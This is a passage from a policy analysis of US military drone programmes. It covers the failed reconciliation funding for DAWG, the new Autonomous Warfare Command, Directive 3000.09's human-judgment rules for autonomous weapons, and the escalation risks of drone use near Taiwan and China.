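The evidence is clearer on cheap drones used against expensive equipment. In an interview with Task & Purpose, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, pointed to Iran's use of "$100,000 drones destroying multi-million dollar radars". Marks gave the example of a $100,000 drone attacking a $2 billion ship and concluded that the United States was "on the losing end of that cost imposition curve".

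Marks compared the drone's cost with its target's, not with the cost of stopping the drone. Defenders also need enough missiles to keep firing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* said that US operations in 2026 had exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". The war thus strengthened the case for cheap drones but also created an urgent need to spend on other weapons.

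### How the money fell through

Only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the Pentagon's base budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some budget measures by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Pentagon wanted a $350 billion reconciliation bill that would also pay for missile defence and munitions.

Hurst defended this choice in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. He said reconciliation money gave the department more freedom over when to spend and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. The Senate's appropriators, who write the annual spending bills, thought companies would invest in new factories only if they could expect steady orders. They also noted that the Pentagon had committed just half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after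 Congress passed it. Both arguments applied to drones, whose designs go out of date within weeks but whose factories take much longer to build. The appropriators' argument better fit the stated goal of mass production, since a manufacturer cannot plan for millions of drones from a single year's budget.

The political risk was visible by June, when two senior Republican appropriators, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, doubted that the bill would pass (Insinna, 2026, *'Not an option'*). In September, Marks said he did not know whether DAWG would get the full sum, and that its momentum would fade "if we don't get something".

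Marks seemed especially worried about his effort to standardise drones and their controls. On a recent visit to a Special Forces group in Alabama, he had heard that soldiers were using six to eight different systems in one exercise, each requiring different skills. He wanted to pick one or two for everyone. But Hegseth also wants to open the market to many new companies, and the Pentagon will find it hard to do both unless the newcomers build to common standards.

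By 19 November the reconciliation bill had very little support left. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that many Republicans did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Any smaller bill would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Two days later Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, told reporters, "We're out of time for reconciliation."

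The Senate Appropriations Committee had meanwhile proposed a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for Task Force 401. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the base request, DAWG would have $4 billion, about 7 percent of what the Pentagon asked for but nearly 18 times what DAWG had in 2026. The committee also spread the money across the services' accounts, so DAWG could have to negotiate with the services, as Replicator's managers did.

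The same bill provides $47.2 billion for munitions and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. In 2023, Gallagher feared that Replicator would take money from missiles. When appropriators had to choose which parts of the failed plan to rescue, they put far more into missiles than into drones.

Even the $3 billion is only a proposal. When Coons spoke, neither chamber had passed its defence spending bill, and the Pentagon was operating on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. Stopgaps generally hold programmes to the previous year's rate, which for DAWG is $225.9 million a year. Coons expected the final bill to wait for the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January, according to a Breaking Defense article reposted on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page.

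### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth and the Senate had both been considering a drone command for months. In April 2026 Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that a "sub-unified" command, which sits inside an existing command, was coming soon (DefenseScoop, *Hegseth*, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a defence policy bill that proposes rules for autonomous weapons and would permit a full combatant command for robotics under a four-star general (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026). Congressional staff cited Ukraine, which created a separate drone force in 2024, and Russia, which followed in 2025.

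The Air & Space Forces Association, which represents Air Force and Space Force interests, objected that a new command "would greatly complicate" how the services develop, buy and use drones. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that, according to a congressional staffer, Pentagon officials had long disagreed about central control. Some wanted it while the technology was young, with the services taking over later, while others preferred a permanent command. Replicator's experience supports at least a period of central control, because the services had neglected many of the drones it chose. But the services will still have to train most of the people who use drones in battle, and a command that takes over too much could give them a reason to neglect drones again.

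On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, with a target date of 1 October 2027. He said it would have "service-like authorities" and would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Normally the services recruit, train and equip troops, and combatant commands direct them in war. Special Operations Command is the main precedent for combining these roles, since Congress gave it its own budget and the power to buy equipment. AutoWarCom is separate from U.S. Southern Command's similarly named organisation, which serves only that regional command (U.S. Southern Command, 2026, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*).

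A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the new command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from his post as director of DIU. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who has developed uncrewed systems for special operations, is his chief operating officer. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an October letter in which they promised to move buying decisions and money closer to front-line troops, and to judge success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a solution that can be produced at scale. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

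West and Strasiser set near-term deadlines in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the joint force and direct the services to create career fields in robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** consult Congress on the command's buying powers and other service-like authorities.
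- **7 January 2027:** send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.
- **1 October 2027:** reach "initial operational capability", the point at which the command can begin its work.

None of these deadlines specifies a number of drones. In 2023, by contrast, Hicks promised thousands of systems and left the institutions largely unchanged.

Vincent reported that a new unified combatant command needs authorisation in law. The Senate's policy bill could provide it, but the House and Senate must first agree on a final text. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation would let AutoWarCom use powers the Pentagon already has, much as Replicator did, but it cannot supply new money. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the command's start-up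 funds were also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill.

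## Human control and the risk of escalation

Hicks said in 2023 that some Replicator systems would only gather intelligence and others would carry weapons (Klare, *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, 2023). It was less clear who would choose the targets. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that officials insisted humans would always be in control, but that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment.

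"In control" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person launches a group of drones and can call them back. The experts Bajak cited expected that within a few years, faster computing and communication between machines would push people into the second, supervisory role, especially with swarms. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said that in 2023 the Pentagon's AI mostly helped people make sense of information.

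The weapons the Pentagon later named mostly leave the choice of target to a person. The operator of a Switchblade 600, which made up over half the planned purchase, watches its video feed, picks the target and can call off the attack. The classified weapons may work differently, and the public record doesn't establish whether Replicator bought any weapon that selects its own targets.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

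Directive 3000.09 is the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It dates from 2012, and Hicks signed the current version in January 2023, seven months before announcing Replicator. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The US government defended leaving it flexible in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the mission, and that judgment does not require manual control. On this view, a commander who sends a weapon to hunt warships in an empty stretch of sea for one hour has exercised judgment, even if nobody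 sees the ship it hits. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, whom Klare quotes, thinks that letting sensors rather than people decide whom to kill crosses a moral line, and a commander's earlier choice of area and time would not resolve that objection.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and the directive also exempts some autonomous ones used for supervised defence or for non-lethal attacks on equipment:

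| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Homes in on a target that an operator selected | No |
| Selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Defends a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attack, under supervision, firing only at equipment | No |
| Defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle, under supervision, firing only at equipment | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment | No |

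A weapon that needs senior review is reviewed before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon can stay within the time and area its commander intended. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. In 2023, Hicks was deputy secretary and Grady was vice chairman, so the people choosing Replicator's systems would also have had a say in whether an autonomous weapon could skip or pass review.

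The policy allows the Pentagon to field a weapon that selects human targets if the senior officials approve it, and the Pentagon can also rewrite the policy. Many of the counter-drone weapons in Replicator 2 probably need no senior review, because they defend crewed bases against other machines.

The review also assumes that a weapon stays roughly the same once officials have approved it. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain why this assumption is less safe for AI. Commanders will want to retrain a drone's software on recent battlefield data, but small changes to the data can alter the drone's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and military advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. This could catch problems while they are still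 easy to fix. But companies would be free to ignore the advice, and the Pentagon would still have to test the version it sends to troops.

### One operator, many drones

Human judgment is easiest to exercise when each operator flies one drone, but a thousand drones would then need a thousand operators, plus reliefs, and a thousand reliable radio links. If each person instead supervises 50 drones, and each drone asks for approval to strike once in ten minutes, the supervisor has an average of 12 seconds per request. But a massed attack works best when the drones arrive together, and if half of them find targets in the same minute, the average falls to 2.4 seconds. That would leave the supervisor hardly any time to check each strike before approving it.

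Supervisors can reduce their workload by approving a group of targets in advance, such as the warships in one harbour, but that approval no longer fits the situation if the ships leave or a hospital ship arrives.

Jamming is a harder problem. A drone that loses its link can fly home, continue to a target its operator has already chosen, or look for a target by itself. If it flies home, the jammer has stopped the attack. Continuing to the chosen target works against a runway but much less well against a moving ship. If the drone can search for and attack its own targets, it is an autonomous weapon under the directive and generally needs senior review.

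Ukrainian and Russian forces have found partial ways around jamming. Some of their drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, and others use software to track the operator's chosen target in the last seconds of flight. The cables are far too short for most Pacific missions, and the software helps only if the radio link lasts until the drone can see its target. The pressure to let drones choose their own targets is therefore stronger in the Pacific than in Ukraine. The coordination software that failed in Replicator's 2025 boat tests would have to work under the same Pacific conditions.

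### The rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet this definition whether a person approves each strike or can intervene only after something has gone wrong.

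Advocacy groups disagreed about the order. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, presented the updated policies as part of a useful modernisation. The EPIC post *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the order gave only "lip service" to civil liberties and constitutional rights. The order's effect on weapons depends almost entirely on the new directive, but it does rescind President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security along with the associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

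The 90-day period ended on 3 September. Wood and Hamilton were still describing the existing senior review nearly three weeks later, and there was no public sign of a revised directive by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile put its own rules into the annual defence policy bill, which it approved on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write the directive's review process into law and require that:

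- operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, with a fail-safe that restores manual control;
- the system keeps records of its targeting data and logic;
- the Pentagon's operational testing office checks that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- the department keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- nobody uses AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

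The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and it did not adopt a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The testing requirement may be difficult to meet because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. The incident repository may be the most useful provision. Outsiders learned about Replicator's boat accidents largely because Reuters obtained videos, and a permanent record would at least let the department learn from accidents that never reach the press.

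O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would effectively override the president's order by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That probably overstates the provision's reach, because it would make the 2023 policy harder to undo, and that policy already allows weapons that select their own targets.

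The bill is not yet law. In July, Senate Democrats who objected to the Iran war blocked debate on it. The vote to begin debate was 50–46, ten short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own version 216–212 on 22 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026) and attached an unrelated bill on voter identification. Senate Republican leaders lacked the votes for the voting measure, Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). The Senate had taken no further step by 1 September, according to the legislative news site Legis1. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The bill lapses if the two chambers do not agree before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Its autonomy provisions would have a good chance of returning because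 both parties support them. They largely follow a proposal by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted that text into the draft bill.

### Easier to lose and easier to shoot down

Drones can make a crisis worse even when people control them perfectly. A leader who would not risk a pilot near an enemy's coast may send a drone, so there are more encounters. The other side, expecting little reaction to the loss of a machine, is more willing to shoot it down. The drone's owner must then retaliate or accept that its drones can be shot down without consequence. If this happens often enough, one side may misjudge what the other will tolerate.

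A counterargument is that losing a machine gives leaders less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. After Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and continued its flights. Either response would have been much harder to defend at home if a crew had died.

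Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave teams of military and national security professionals similar crises but varied whether the aircraft they lost had a crew. Teams that lost a drone generally responded with more restraint. The comparison helps isolate the effect of the crew, so it is better evidence than a single wargame. In his book *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make leaders more willing to start operations but also help them limit the response when something goes wrong.

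Whether drones raise the overall risk therefore depends on whether they increase the number of incidents by more than they reduce the chance that each one escalates. If they triple the number of incidents but halve the chance of escalation, the total risk goes up by half. Nobody has good estimates of those numbers for a Taiwan crisis. Lin-Greenberg studied remotely piloted drones, so his results don't show how a government would react if an autonomous weapon fired by mistake. Reactions to the loss of a few surveillance drones are also a poor guide to how a government would react to a thousand armed ones heading for a fleet.

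### When machines react first

The speed of autonomous systems could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which one side widens a conflict by crossing a line it did not know about or did not mean to cross. Suppose both sides have patrol boats set to return fire automatically. One boat misidentifies a flare as a missile and fires, a boat on the other side fires back, and nearby systems join in. The commanders learn of the battle only after it has happened, and each sees evidence that the other side attacked.

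In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe a wargame they ran with advanced autonomous systems in a future East Asian crisis involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines, and the machines' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

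Unlike Lin-Greenberg's experiment, this game tested autonomous systems. But it was a single exploratory game about imagined technology, with no comparison group of players using crewed forces. It shows how the chain of events could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would. The game is also six years old, and the technology and officers' experience with drones have changed a great deal since.

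Automation can also give commanders more time to decide. A frightened crew may fire first to save their own lives, but a commander can order an uncrewed boat to hold fire and accept its loss. The danger comes mainly from the settings people choose, and in a crisis they will be under pressure to choose ones that let the system act faster. An earlier warning came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified and shot down a British and an American aircraft. Soldiers were supervising the system but had very little time to question it.

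Some mistakes would be dangerous with or without autonomy. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A drone sent to destroy conventional launchers might hit nuclear forces, and Beijing could read this as an attempt to disarm China. A human operator probably could not tell which warhead a missile carried either, so the commander would need to decide beforehand whether to hunt such launchers.

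### Launchers as targets

Drone stockpiles near Taiwan could encourage either side to shoot first. Chinese commanders might want to destroy the launchers before the United States can use them. American commanders would expect this and want to launch early. Each side's preparations would then look like the start of an attack to the other. If the launchers were in Japan or the Philippines, a Chinese strike on them would also bring another country into the war.

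Spreading the drones across many sites weakens the case for striking first. Sixteen accurate missiles could destroy ten depots holding a thousand drones, with six to spare. If the same drones were stored in 200 containers, five to each, sixteen missiles could destroy at most 80. Putting the drones on ships, as Admiral Paparo suggested for the Switchblade, concentrates them again, though ships can move.

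Supporters of Replicator also make a broader argument that the drones could prevent a war by convincing China that an attack would fail, a strategy known as deterrence by denial. Hicks wanted China's leaders to weigh the risks every day and conclude that "today is not the day" to attack. Paparo told The Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would buy about a month for other forces to arrive. If Chinese leaders believed him, they might not start a war that could escalate. But they would have to believe that the drones exist, work and can survive a first strike. Replicator's secrecy and its delivery of only hundreds of drones made it harder to convince them.

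*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), by Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell of the Center for a New American Security, mainly examines which drones would help to defend Taiwan. It recommends a mix of cheap drones and more capable ones with longer range, which supports the denial argument if the United States buys that mix. The study covers systems with varying degrees of autonomy, but it does not test what makes leaders escalate, so it can't settle whether the same drones would make a crisis more stable before the fighting starts.

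### China's programmes

Replicator may also have encouraged China to build more drones, which would give the Pentagon a reason to buy more. But it did not start the competition. In 2020, three years before Hicks's speech, a Chinese state-owned electronics company tested a truck-mounted launcher with 48 tubes for small attack drones. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large undersea drones at a military parade in September 2025. That December, the Jiu Tian, a large jet drone designed to release smaller ones, made its first flight.

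These programmes are real, but parades and test flights do not show how many systems Chinese units have or how autonomous those systems are. China's clear advantage is that its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so it could probably expand military production faster than the United States. This makes it risky for the United States to try to win by numbers alone, as Clark argued in 2023. China also had its own military and commercial reasons to build drones, which weakens the claim that American restraint would have kept the competition small.

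Countries have agreed on few limits for military AI. Bajak reported that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed the US-led declaration on responsible military AI as of November 2023. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that a weapon with a working off switch would not count. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement has no means of verification and does not cover conventional drones, including any that might strike a nuclear launcher by mistake.
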